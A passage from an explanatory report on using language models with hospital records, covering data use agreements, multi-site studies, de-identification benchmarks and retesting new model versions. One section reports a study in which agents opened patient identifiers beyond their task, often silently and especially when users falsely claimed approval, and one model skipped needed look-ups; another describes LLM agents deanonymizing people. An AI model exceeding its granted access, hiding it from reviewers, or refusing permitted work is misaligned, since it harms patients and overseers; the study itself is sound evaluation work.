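Published deployments already do parts of this. For each new automation, Stanford keeps a set of test cases with answers that clinicians have agreed on, and reruns them whenever a vendor updates or withdraws the model behind it. Saint-Luc first tests a new model on medical exam questions and its own standard tasks. The hospital's champions then use the model in real work, for longer if the change is large, and the hospital releases or rejects it on their advice.

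A fixed model can also start to fail when the hospital's own records change, for example if a department starts writing its notes in a new format. Stanford periodically pulls the records of some test patients again and compares them with the originals, which can reveal such changes.

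## Shared datasets and projects with several partners

The Ohio hospital could ask its partner clinic for an exception, but researchers who download a shared dataset usually have to accept the holder's terms as they stand, even if their own hospital has approved a model for patient data. In the Institute for Research Software's *GenAI and Data Governance for Researchers*, published in November 2026, Kamilla Kopec-Harding warns that a tool an institution has approved may still be unsuitable for data the institution received under a sharing agreement.

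### PhysioNet's two notices

The Laboratory for Computational Physiology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology distributes medical data through the website PhysioNet. Its best-known dataset, MIMIC, contains de-identified records from a Boston hospital, including hundreds of thousands of discharge summaries. Language-model researchers rely on MIMIC because few other collections of real clinical notes are open to outsiders.

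To get access, each researcher takes a course on research ethics and HIPAA and signs a data use agreement. In PhysioNet's current version, researchers promise not to try to identify anyone, to keep the data secure and not to share access to it "with anyone else". The agreement doesn't mention APIs or AI, but PhysioNet explained in two later notices how it applies to language models.

PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) treats sending records through a company's API as sharing them with a third party, which the agreement forbids. It suggests that researchers could instead use OpenAI's models on Azure, Amazon Bedrock, Gemini on Google's Vertex AI, or Claude. The notice is dated April 2023, but PhysioNet must have edited it later, because Google launched Gemini that December. On Azure, researchers have to apply to switch off human review. For the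 other services, PhysioNet mostly reassures researchers that the company won't train its models on the data. It sets no limit on how long any of the companies may store the text.

PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (24 September 2025) prohibits outside services from storing MIMIC data and strongly recommends that researchers run models on their own machines. It advises anyone who uses a cloud service to confirm that the service keeps nothing, does not train on the data and has no human reviewers. PhysioNet endorses no platform, and warns that a service claiming zero retention may still not meet these requirements because of its internal logging or caching.

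A team that still relies on the 2023 list could break the newer rule. Bedrock is on that list, but Anthropic requires 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5.2 there unless it has approved the customer for zero retention. The 2025 notice predates the systems that store monitored text in the customer's own cloud account, so a team that wants to use one should ask PhysioNet first.

PhysioNet's 2025 notice probably requires researchers to get zero retention in the contract, confirm it in the account settings and keep dated copies of both. Taken literally, the notice may rule out every commercial API, because it tells researchers not to use a service whose data handling they cannot fully verify, and no customer can inspect a vendor's monitoring logs. Zero-retention terms also have exceptions, for example for flagged text. But PhysioNet probably would not have listed the settings to check if it meant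 to forbid all such services.

Researchers have applied the rules in different ways. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) ran every model on a server that only the team's credentialed members could reach. *EarlyDx* (2026), which tested how well models diagnose emergency patients, used local models for the full dataset. It sent only the 6,975 test cases to GPT-5.5 on Azure, with human review disabled, and to Claude Opus 4.8 under a zero-retention agreement. This limited the data that either company could hold. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) justifies using Google's and Microsoft's clouds by stating that the deployments were HIPAA-compliant. This is a weaker argument, because HIPAA allows a vendor to store data and PhysioNet does not.

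A hospital that has zero retention under an OpenAI BAA may not be allowed to use that setting for MIMIC. OpenAI's March 2026 guide limits the special retention settings to HIPAA data unless the customer has signed separate retention terms, which require OpenAI to approve the additional use. MIMIC is de-identified, so using these settings for it probably requires that approval.

The promise not to share access also applies within the researcher's hospital. If the hospital's gateway stores full prompts, IT staff who have never signed PhysioNet's agreement may be able to read MIMIC notes in the logs. The team should ask the gateway's administrators to stop storing the project's text or to restrict the log to people with PhysioNet access.

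### Why de-identified records still have rules

Researchers who use MIMIC have less freedom than a hospital has under HIPAA with its own de-identified notes, because the agreement they signed to get the data binds them whether or not HIPAA applies.

Data holders have good reasons for these limits. De-identification can miss identifying details, and PhysioNet's agreement requires researchers to report any passage that might identify someone. Researchers also promise not to try to identify the person, but a model company has made no such promise to PhysioNet.

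A data holder also can't recall copies once they have left its control. UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 British volunteers. Its *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes how de-identified data from its cloud platform ended up for sale on a consumer website, in breach of UK Biobank's agreement with the researchers and their institutions. UK Biobank closed the platform in April 2026. UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP* announced a phased reopening from September, at first without any downloads of results.

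The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) warned in May 2025 that generative models may memorise and leak their training data. Under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), researchers should treat any model they derive from MIMIC as sensitive and share it only through PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the original data. A team that fine-tuned a vendor's model on MIMIC would therefore have created a sensitive model on the vendor's machines.

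These limits mainly hurt research. Hospitals mostly buy commercial models, which a team limited to local models can't test. Judging by Stanford's lung study, the harm may be small for narrow extraction tasks.

### What other data holders allow

NIH controls access to large collections of human genomic data, and researchers who put this data into "public generative AI tools" break their agreement, according to NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025). NIH gives third-party tools as an example but does not explain whether a private contract with zero retention would make a difference. The agreement also forbids giving the data to anyone the access request doesn't name, unless NIH approves in writing, so a researcher who thinks a university's own Azure account is not public should still ask NIH first. Institutions'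 own systems must also meet a strict federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171, to hold the data, according to COGR, an association of American research institutions.

All of Us, an NIH programme that collects health data from volunteers, has a more explicit rule. Its *Policy Questions* bars researchers from sending individual-level data to any outside system, "even if the data is not stored or used", so zero retention makes no difference. Researchers may run models inside the programme's online Workbench. They may also send summary statistics to an outside model if the statistics reveal no group of fewer than 20 people.

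UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* bars researchers from putting participants' data into "publicly available" generative AI. UK Biobank also restricts the use of private deployments, because it does not let researchers download individual records from its platform. It has accepted no requests for exemptions since May 2026.

The Center for Health Information and Analysis (CHIA), a Massachusetts state agency, has one of the broadest clauses. Its standard agreement (CHIA, 2026) forbids recipients to put CHIA data into any "environment that utilizes artificial intelligence" without written permission. Read literally, this could cover a spreadsheet program with a built-in assistant.

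| Holder | Date of the rules | May a commercial model read individual records? | What about models trained on the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet (MIMIC) | 2024 and 2025 | Only with zero retention, and PhysioNet prefers local models | Researchers may share them only through PhysioNet |
| NIH (controlled-access genomic data) | March 2025 | Not through public or third-party tools | Researchers may share them only with other approved users and must delete them when the project closes |
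| All of Us | Undated | No, unless it runs inside the Workbench | Researchers may not export them |
| UK Biobank | Undated, with an update in May 2026 | Not through publicly available tools, and the records stay on the platform | Researchers may share them if they cannot reproduce participants' data |
| CHIA | February 2026 | Only with written permission | Researchers need written permission to train them |

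Data holders can change these terms at short notice. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) distributes national hospital data through its HCUP project. AHRQ's January 2026 *Data Use Agreement for HCUP Nationwide Databases* contains no clause on AI, but under AHRQ's *Requirements for Publishing with HCUP Data*, authors must now confirm that they followed the agreement's restrictions on AI. Each user signs personally and can face a civil penalty of up to $16,443, so it is worth checking the current agreement before starting and again before publishing.

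### Whose agreement covers a study at several hospitals

A BAA or DPA covers the customer that signed it, so the contract that applies depends on whose account sends the request. Suppose the Ohio hospital leads a heart failure study with hospitals in Boston and Hamburg, and each contributes 2,000 notes.

If the Boston hospital sends its notes to OpenAI through its own account, Boston's BAA applies. If Boston gives the notes to Ohio and Ohio sends them through its account, Ohio's BAA applies, even if Boston negotiated better terms. A Boston researcher using a Boston account can't rely on Ohio's BAA. Under OpenAI's March guide, customers must activate the retention setting separately for each organisation identifier and ask in writing to add an identifier after signing.

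Ohio's BAA with OpenAI does not give Ohio a right to Boston's notes. Boston needs its own lawful basis to share them for research, and the terms of sharing must allow Ohio to send them to a model vendor. If Ohio instead processes the notes as a service for Boston's own operations, Ohio is Boston's business associate and the two need their own BAA.

OpenAI allows a HIPAA-regulated customer to handle PHI from several covered entities. Under the March guide, the customer must have all necessary permissions, including from each covered entity. If an entity withdraws its permission, the customer must delete all content that contains that entity's PHI, including conversations and uploaded files. This would be difficult if Ohio had put three hospitals' notes into one batch file. Ohio can avoid this by giving each partner its own project and files. It also has to be able to find a withdrawing partner's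 notes in its own logs, which OpenAI's deletion rule does not cover.

Ohio's DPA with OpenAI does not authorise Hamburg to send notes to Ohio. Sending them there is a transfer outside Europe and needs its own legal mechanism. If the hospitals decide together why and how to use the notes, the GDPR makes them joint controllers, and they must agree on what each is responsible for.

### How one partner's rules limit the whole study

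Suppose Ohio's contract allows OpenAI to store notes for 30 days, Boston's consent forms promise patients that no outside company will store their records, and Hamburg's ethics committee approved the study only for processing on the hospital's own computers.

If Ohio pools all 6,000 notes, its system must follow the strictest rule on each point, because any request might contain any patient's note. Boston's promise rules out 30-day storage for all the notes. Hamburg's approval rules out commercial models and also prevents Hamburg from sending its notes to Ohio. A rule that applies to a third of the notes would therefore determine the method for the rest, or prevent the pooling.

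Kopec-Harding advises researchers not to use AI if it was not part of the original ethics approval. An ethics committee can approve an amendment, but including the model in the first application is quicker. An application that names a single snapshot may need an amendment every time the vendor retires one, while an application that mentions only "a language model" gives the committee little to assess. It is better to state the conditions, such as no storage by the vendor and processing in the EU, and to name the current version in an annex that the team updates.

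Researchers can still use commercial models for work that does not involve the data. In *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of intensive-care records from Mannheim, Germany, the researchers used Claude to help with code and several AI tools to comment on the manuscript. In line with their data use agreements, they gave these tools no patient-level data. Keeping the data separate takes care with a coding agent, which may be able to open any file in its working folder.

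National law can exclude a partner regardless of which model a project uses. NIH bars access to its controlled-access repositories from "countries of concern", according to the University of Pittsburgh. These include China, so a partner there could not work on data from these repositories even with a local model.

### Separate processing or a single host

When one partner has strict rules, each hospital can process its own notes under its own contract and share only the results. In the heart-failure study, Boston could use zero retention, Hamburg a local model and Ohio its existing arrangement.

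When partners use different models, differences between the models may look like differences between patients. Suppose 40% of patients in both Ohio and Boston have swollen ankles. If Ohio's model finds 95% of these cases and Boston's finds 85%, Ohio will report 38% and Boston 34%. The partners can reduce this problem by running the same open-weight model with the same instructions at every site. Each hospital should also have doctors check the model's results on a sample of its notes, because a model may perform differently on another hospital's notes, especially in another language.

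Results may still be patient data. The Mannheim team did not release its individual predictions because they contained patient identifiers and recorded values. Hospitals should share totals where the analysis allows it, and the partner agreement should cover any patient-level results.

Alternatively, one partner or an outside body can host all the notes and run the models in its own secure environment, as All of Us does. Everyone then uses the same model version, and the study needs only one main security review. But every partner must have permission to send its notes there, and the host's rules apply to all of them. UK LLC, a secure research environment for British long-term health studies, does not let researchers bring in pre-trained models, which rules out practically every language model. A closure by the host can also halt every project at once, as UK Biobank's did.

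For the heart-failure study, separate processing is the better choice because no hospital has to change its promises. A single host makes more sense when researchers need to link a patient's records from several institutions, since no single hospital has the full history.

### What the partner agreement should fix

The partners should write down the model arrangements before anyone sends a note, whichever way they divide the work.

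| Item | What the agreement should state | Problem it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact snapshot, and who may approve a replacement | One hospital moves to a new version and its results shift |
| Route | The vendor, the platform, the account holder, and the BAA or DPA that applies | A researcher uses an account that no agreement covers |
| Region | Where the vendor stores and processes the notes | A request leaves Europe because a programmer used the ordinary address |
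| Retention | The vendor's setting, its exceptions and any banned features | A batch job leaves 2,000 notes on the vendor's servers |
| Logs | Who stores prompts and replies, who may read them, and when they are deleted | Ohio still holds Boston's notes after Boston leaves |
| Notice of change | How quickly each partner passes on news from its vendor or about its own systems | Hamburg learns of a new retention rule after it takes effect |

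CHIA's agreement has useful wording for several of these items. Recipients must keep the data at the storage site they named, maintain a dated list of everyone with access, and bind contractors to the same restrictions. They must report data breaches and changes that weaken security within 48 hours.

Planned model changes need a different timetable. If a vendor gives 60 days' notice before it retires a version, and a partner takes a month to pass that on, three hospitals have only 30 days to test a replacement. With a one-week deadline for passing on the notice, they would have at least 53 days. The agreement should also let any partner withhold its own notes from the new model until its reviewers have approved that model.

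## Experiments on whether the safeguards work

Partners who agree on how to share notes assume that software can find the names in a note, that nobody can identify a patient once those names are removed, that an AI tool opens only the records it needs, and that a new model version works about as well as the old one. Researchers have tested all four assumptions, mostly since 2025, and none holds completely.

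### Finding the identifiers

Recall and precision describe how well a tool removes identifiers. Recall is the share of identifiers the tool finds, and precision is the share of removed passages that were identifiers. If a note contains 20 identifiers and a tool removes 25 passages, 19 of them correctly, its recall is 95% and its precision is 76%. Many papers combine the two measures into an F1 score, which gives equal weight to missed identifiers, which expose patients, and wrong removals, which delete clinical content.

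*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) compared several de-identification tools on the same notes. Two older programs, deid and Philter, use word lists and patterns. The Stanford/Penn de-identifier is a small neural network trained on annotated medical reports. Burkin's toolkit combines patterns with Gemma 4, an open-weight language model that can run inside the hospital, and can add a network trained on clinical notes. The test notes came from one Boston hospital, with invented identifiers replacing the real ones.

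| Tool | Nursing notes: recall | Nursing notes: precision | Discharge summaries: recall | Discharge summaries: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philter (rules) | 91.5% | 6.7% | 99.4% | 72.5% |
| deid (rules, with lists made for the nursing notes) | 97.3% | 72.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| Stanford/Penn (trained network) | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% |
| Gemma 4 with patterns | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
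| Gemma 4 with patterns and a trained network | 98.9% | 54.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |

No tool did best on every test. Philter found almost everything in the discharge summaries, but about 14 of every 15 passages it removed from the nursing notes were not identifiers. The Stanford/Penn tool's low recall on the summaries (73.8%) came almost entirely from missing bare names that Burkin's software had generated to fill ambiguous gaps. Its recall on the other identifiers exceeded 99%, so the low figure may reflect the test as much as the tool. All these recall figures are slightly too high, because an identifier counted as found if the tool removed any part of it.

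The local language model needed one graphics card with 16 GB of memory and took about 7.5 seconds per discharge summary, so 10,000 summaries would take about 21 hours. When Burkin asked the model to check its own list of identifiers, it discarded about a quarter of the genuine ones. A hospital that adds a second pass should therefore test whether it makes de-identification worse.

### Commercial services and models

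Hospitals can use commercial cloud services or a general-purpose model to find identifiers. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 3,650 reports from Oxford hospitals that clinicians had labelled by hand. *Improving the Performance of Radiology Report De-identification with Large-Scale Training* (Prakash, Attias and colleagues, 2025) tested three cloud services on 1,023 radiology reports from the University of Pennsylvania. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 100 notes from the cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital.

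| Service or model | Study | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure's de-identification service | Kuo and colleagues | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4, with ten examples | Kuo and colleagues | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| Azure's de-identification service | Prakash and colleagues | 79.5% | 70.4% |
| Amazon Comprehend Medical | Prakash and colleagues | 77.3% | 73.6% |
| Google Cloud | Prakash and colleagues | 73.7% | 55.3% |
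| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Palacios and colleagues | 96.0% | 88.3% |

Azure's service found 97.6% of names in the Oxford study, where nearly all the names belonged to staff, but only 14.5% of staff names in the Pennsylvania study. The gap more likely comes from how the studies matched labels than from the service itself. To protect patients, Prakash and colleagues sent the cloud services only copies in which their own model had replaced the identifiers it found. They then scored the services against that model's labels, which favoured their model, and it scored well above them.

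Vendors' own comparisons need the same care. Kocaman, Santas and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Zero-Shot Commercial APIs Deliver Regulatory-Grade Clinical Text DeIdentification?* that a John Snow Labs product beat Azure, Amazon and GPT-4o by 5% to 10%, but the paper comes from John Snow Labs. They also estimate that Azure and Amazon charge $13,125 and $14,525 to process a million notes, which is less than 1.5 cents a note, so price should matter less than accuracy for most projects.

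The Texas study shows why a tool that works in one hospital can fail in another. Of the 211 identifiers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed, 61 were local, such as "TCH" for the hospital or the name of one of its buildings. When the researchers named four types of local identifier in the instructions, those 61 misses fell to 13. But precision fell from 88.1% to 80.7%, and adding examples of what to leave alone recovered only part of the loss. Palacios and colleagues wrote these instructions after studying errors in the same 100 notes, so the gain on new notes would probably be smaller.

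The human labels were also incomplete. The models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them judged all 49 to be real identifiers. On the ten notes with the most disagreement, correcting the labels cut the recall of Sonnet 4.6 under its original instructions from 97.2% to 84.7%. The drop would be smaller on the other notes, which had less disagreement. Oxford had a milder version of the same problem. Every disagreement between its clinicians arose because one of them had overlooked a word.

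A model vendor learns little from a local term like "TCH" because it already knows which hospital owns the account, but in a dataset shared with strangers the same term considerably narrows the search for a patient.

### What 99% recall leaves behind

Suppose a tool with 99% recall removes identifiers from 10,000 notes that contain 20 identifiers each. It would miss about 2,000 of the 200,000 identifiers. If the misses are independent, each note has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of being completely clean, so about 18% of the notes, or roughly 1,800, would still contain at least one identifier.

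The result is sensitive to both assumptions:

| Recall | 5 identifiers per note | 20 per note | 50 per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% of notes still contain one | 64% | 92% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |

Real notes span this whole range. The nursing notes in Burkin's test averaged fewer than one identifier each, the Texas cancer notes about 53 and the discharge summaries about 59. Note length matters more than most project plans allow for. A tool that is acceptable for brief nursing notes may miss at least one identifier in a third or more of the discharge summaries.

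Misses are not really independent. A tool that does not recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time it appears in a chart. This clustering leaves fewer notes with a leftover identifier, but the affected notes expose more. If the 2,000 misses came four to a note, they would affect 500 notes instead of 1,800.

It is better to measure whole notes directly. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* (Dorémus, Russon and colleagues, 2025) did this with 3,000 French emergency notes. The best model it tested, a fine-tuned version of the open-weight Mistral 7B, had a recall of 93.3% at the level of whole notes, so about one note in 15 still contained something the model should have removed. Only four notes still contained a name, and one of those names was a patient's.

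A leftover date is much less harmful than a leftover surname, and most of the identifiers in these studies are dates or staff names. In the Oxford study, 31 of the 6,901 names belonged to patients. A project should ask for recall on patients' names separately, because a tool can score well overall and still miss many of them. Some tools replace identifiers with realistic false ones instead of blanks, a method known as hiding in plain sight, so that a reader cannot easily tell a leftover name from an invented one.

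### What cleaning costs in clinical usefulness

In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) ran several tools on 204 Canadian referral letters to rheumatologists and 2,000 American discharge summaries. For three tools on each set, they sampled 500 wrongly removed items, and physicians rated the seriousness of every loss that changed the clinical meaning.

The language model Llama 3.3 wrongly removed about 2,400 words or word fragments from the referral letters, and a combination of two conventional tools wrongly removed about 29,600. A larger share of Llama's errors changed the clinical meaning (18%, compared with 3%), but multiplying each total by its share gives fewer meaningful losses for Llama, roughly 430 compared with 830, or about two per letter compared with four. On the discharge summaries, 50% of Llama's sampled errors were meaningful. In both sets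 of documents, physicians rated roughly three quarters of Llama's meaningful losses as serious.

Medical language makes some of these errors hard to avoid. Doctors name many conditions after people, and a tool that takes the "Colles" in "Colles fracture" for a surname deletes the diagnosis. In Oxford, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.949 on histopathology reports, which follow a template, and 0.672 on X-ray reports of bones and joints, which are free text full of specialist terms. Gemma 7B, a small language model, made up medical history and treatment advice, which is worse than deleting text because it could mislead anyone who used the cleaned record.

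These studies measured what was removed from the notes, but did not test how much worse a commercial model performs on the cleaned version. The effect may be slight when the model is counting diagnoses, but losing the dates could seriously harm a discharge summary, which depends on the order of events.

### Identifying patients from what remains

Recall measures what share of the listed identifiers a tool found, not whether the rest of the note identifies the patient, as it might for the Dutch sheep farmer with the twin sister. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that HIPAA's safe harbor method suits tables better than narrative notes, because it removes explicit identifiers but leaves in details that correlate with identity.

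This weakness predates language models. Palacios and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney of hospital discharge data from Washington State. The data included the hospital, diagnosis and attending doctor but no names or addresses. Sweeney used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

Language models have greatly reduced the work needed for this kind of matching. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a model-based agent full internet access and text by people who had not used their real names. The agent identified users of the Hacker News forum and participants in interviews run by Anthropic. Its precision was high, meaning that it was usually right when it named someone, and the same work would have taken a human investigator hours. The study did not use medical records, and many patients have not left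 the trail of public text that people who post online have, so its results do not give an identification rate for patients.

Palacios and colleagues cite a closer test, in which a language model tried to match de-identified clinical notes to patients. The best of three de-identification tools had masked all the identifiers, yet the model still matched 9% of the notes. If that rate applied to the project above, the model would match 900 notes out of 10,000, even if de-identification had perfect recall.

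An attacker needs other data to match the notes against, so the risk depends heavily on who holds the notes. A vendor's employee who sees one cleaned note has little reason to investigate and would probably be breaking company rules. A criminal with a leaked archive of 10,000 notes has time and a motive. Hospitals should limit how long a vendor keeps even cleaned notes and have the vendor promise not to identify anyone, even if HIPAA doesn't require either. Searching for matches has also become cheaper, which is a reason to renew older expert determinations.

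### Training text that resurfaces

Dhiman lists two attacks on a model's training data. An outsider may get the model to print training text, or work out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. The second can be harmful on its own. If a developer trained a model only on records from an HIV clinic, anyone who learned that a patient's record was included would also learn the diagnosis.

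Models are more likely to reproduce text that appeared many times during training. This is a concern for medical charts because doctors often copy one day's note into the next. Chen and colleagues found that text copied forward in their lung patients' notes made some questions harder to answer, even for specialists. How often a model reproduces training text also depends on its size, the training method and how hard an attacker tries, so no single percentage describes the risk for clinical text.

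A team that fine-tunes a model on patient notes can test whether the model memorises them. The team adds a few invented patients with made-up record numbers to the training set, then checks whether the finished model completes those numbers correctly. If it does, it has probably memorised details of real patients too. Passing the test is weaker evidence that those details are safe, since a more skilled attacker might succeed where the team failed. The team can also train with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one patient's data can affect the model, but Dhiman notes that this reduces accuracy.

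None of this applies directly to an ordinary API call, which doesn't change the model's weights. The model could reveal the note this way only if the vendor later trained on it, which the business agreements described earlier forbid without the customer's consent. For ordinary calls, the stored copies are the larger concern.

### Records an agent opens but never mentions

A hospital that lets an agent query its records has a different problem, since the agent may look up more than the task needs. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, November 2026) reports a large test of this, in which five models had access to the records of 100 synthetic patients through three tools. Two tools returned clinical information and laboratory results without identifiers. The third returned ten identifying fields, including name, address and Social Security number, and its description limited its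 use to tasks that required them.

Five of the nine tasks, such as staging kidney disease, needed no identifiers, while the other four, such as confirming a date of birth, did. Each identifier was a unique invented value, so the researchers could search the final answer for it. They tested four levels of privacy instructions, from an instruction to gather everything to a strict institutional policy. They also phrased the request in seven ways, six of which put pressure on the model, for example by claiming urgency or approval. They ran 374,000 trials.

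Three models opened identifiers that they did not need:

| Model | Opened identifiers unnecessarily | Opened them and left them out of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% of trials | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |

These figures exclude the trials that told the model to gather everything but include the pressured requests, so they overstate what would happen in normal use. After a plain request, the three models opened identifiers unnecessarily in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials. When the user claimed, without evidence, that someone had approved all the tools, the rate was 43% to 76%. For a hospital, routine questions are therefore less of a concern than a user who claims permission the agent cannot check, or a badly written template that includes such a claim.

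GPT-5.5 opened identifiers unnecessarily in 0.5% of trials without a privacy instruction and in no trials with one. Claude Opus 4.8 never did so, but under the milder privacy instruction it skipped 15.4% of the look-ups that the tasks required, so a clerk who asked it for a patient's phone number might not have received it. Lee and colleagues ran these two models only once, with different settings from the others, so the comparison between models is rough.

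Under the strictest policy, the three weaker models still opened identifiers in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials. In about half to nine tenths of those cases, no identifier appeared in the answer, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed most of the unnecessary access. The extra data did not make the answers noticeably more complete, although the two models that scored completeness agreed only moderately.

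The researchers then tested a check before each use of the identifier tool, on DeepSeek's requests under the strictest policy. Without the check, silent access occurred in 3.7% of trials. When DeepSeek checked its own requests, the rate fell almost to zero, but the check blocked 1.3% of the needed look-ups. Claude Opus 4.8, used as the checker, let no unnecessary requests through and blocked 0.6% of the needed ones. These are best-case results, because the checkers received the same rule that the researchers had used to label the tasks. Using a second company's model as the checker also means sending that company the request, which may need its own contract.

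A simpler control works when the hospital knows the task in advance. For example, a kidney-staging tool can run without access to the identifier tool, so there is no identifier access to check.

Lee and colleagues present their test as a stricter standard than HIPAA's minimum necessary rule, one that a hospital might choose for agents. They also recommend that audit logs record each tool the agent used, for which task and for what purpose. This is useful even if a hospital doesn't adopt the standard, because a hospital that stores only prompts and final replies cannot tell which records the agent opened in between.

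In the experiment, one tool gave access to identifiers and the others to clinical facts, but a real clinic letter contains both. An agent that opens the letter to find a kidney result also gets the patient's name, and rules about tools can't prevent this unless the hospital has removed identifiers from the letters first.

### What changes when the model changes

A newer version of a model can do worse on a task the old one handled well. Chen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same ten yes-or-no questions about the same 100 lung patients. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 92.0%. The important change was in recall, the share of true "yes" answers that the model gave, which fell from 91.3% to 79.6% while precision barely changed. A registry that switched versions would have gone from missing about nine in every 100 findings to missing about 20, and the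 entries it did record would have looked as reliable as before.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the researchers had refined their instructions on GPT-4o and ran Claude without its extended reasoning. Better instructions might have closed the gap. But a hospital that changes only the model's name in its code would also be running the new model with instructions written for the old one, and on patients' data.

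Other studies also suggest that instructions written for one model do not work reliably on another. *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*, a study at several hospitals, found that the best instructions varied considerably from model to model. In the Texas test, naming the local identifiers improved recall for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 but reduced it by 14 points for MiniMax M2.5. A hospital that replaces a model should allow time to rewrite its instructions as well as to retest.

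Some of the variation between two test runs is chance. Most of the older models in the lung study had a setting that minimizes randomness, and they gave nearly the same answers on all ten runs. The researchers could not turn down the randomness of the reasoning models, whose answers matched across runs 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and question. A team that runs a new reasoning model once and sees a two-point drop should run it again before drawing conclusions.

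### How many notes a retest needs

Chen and colleagues chose 100 patients because they knew of no established sample-size guidelines for evaluating language models. A hospital can use standard statistics for paired comparisons to choose its sample size. It runs the old and new versions on the same notes, and only the notes that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better.

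Suppose the old version is right on 95% of notes, and the hospital wants to detect a drop to 90%. Suppose also that the new version gets 7% of notes wrong that the old one got right, and corrects 2% that the old one got wrong. The versions then differ on 9% of notes, which is *d* = 0.09, and the net drop is δ = 0.05. The number of notes needed is approximately:

n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²))² ÷ δ²

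Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size. The result is (0.588 + 0.248)² ÷ 0.0025, or about 280 notes. If the hospital tested each version on different notes, it would need about 430 notes per version.

The number rises steeply as the drop gets smaller. Every row of the table assumes that the old version is right on 95% of notes and that the new one corrects 2%.

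| Accuracy of the new version | Drop to detect | Notes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10 points | About 110 |
| 90% | 5 points | About 280 |
| 92% | 3 points | About 610 |
| 94% | 1 point | About 3,900 |

A test on 100 notes can therefore detect a large drop in quality but will usually miss a moderate one. Asking ten questions about each note, as in the lung study, gives more information, but less than ten times as much, because a confusing note tends to cause several wrong answers.

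A small test can miss rare dangerous errors. If a model gets a drug dose wrong in one letter in 200, a test of 100 letters will contain no such error about 61% of the time. A hospital must check about 300 letters and find no dangerous errors before it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

At ten minutes a note, 280 notes would take a clinician about 47 hours. For extraction tasks, the hospital does this work once and reuses the agreed answers for each new version. For summaries, someone has to read every new draft. The team should also keep the notes it uses to improve its instructions separate from those it uses for the final test, because instructions tuned to a set of notes will score misleadingly well on those notes.

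### What the laboratory leaves out

Real notes are messier than most test notes. Researchers can rarely share genuine identifiers, so many tests use invented ones, which Burkin warns may be more regular. The Canadian referral letters, which included scanned and handwritten pages, were closer to everyday conditions. In that study, the F1 scores of three tools fell by 5% to 25% as the texts got longer. Its longest discharge summary had about 6,000 tokens, while the median request to Duke's record-search tool has several hundred thousand.

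Some models may have been trained on the test material. The public package for deid includes the identifiers from the nursing notes, so Burkin concedes that a model trained on web data could have learned them. Aghakasiri and colleagues have the same concern about a tool whose developers pre-trained it on MIMIC, the source of the study's discharge summaries. Such training would make a tool score higher on the test than on a hospital's own notes.

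Tests can also make a tool look worse than it would in normal use. The Stanford tool TiDE normally receives a list of each patient's known names and numbers from the record system. Palacios and colleagues switched that list off so that every tool had the same input, and TiDE's recall on the cancer notes was 75.9%. On 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, its recall was about 97% with or without the list. Its poor result on the cancer notes may therefore be due more to the notes than to the missing list, but only a test on the hospital's own records with the list switched on would settle this.

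Most of this work used notes in English, so it gives Dutch or German hospitals little evidence about how the safeguards would work on their own notes. Palacios and colleagues also did not measure whether their tools missed more identifiers for some groups of patients than for others. A model trained on few Vietnamese or Somali names might well miss more of them, and an average over all patients would not show this.

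A hospital can test its own de-identification tool on a modest sample. If staff mark 300 identifiers by hand and the tool finds all of them, its recall is probably above 99%. Six typical discharge summaries would supply that many, at 50 or more identifiers each, but they would contain the names of only six patients. A better sample would draw the 300 from several hundred patients and include the kinds of names and letters that the tool is most likely to get wrong.

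## Surveys, incidents and enforcement

The experiments above tested tools that a hospital had chosen and set up, so they have little bearing on a doctor who pastes a clinic letter into ChatGPT on a personal phone, where the hospital has no gateway, no de-identification software and no BAA. Surveys are the main evidence on how often this happens. Companies that sell to hospitals paid for most of them, and few asked whether respondents had entered identifiable patient data, which is what a privacy officer most needs to know.

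### How many staff use unapproved tools

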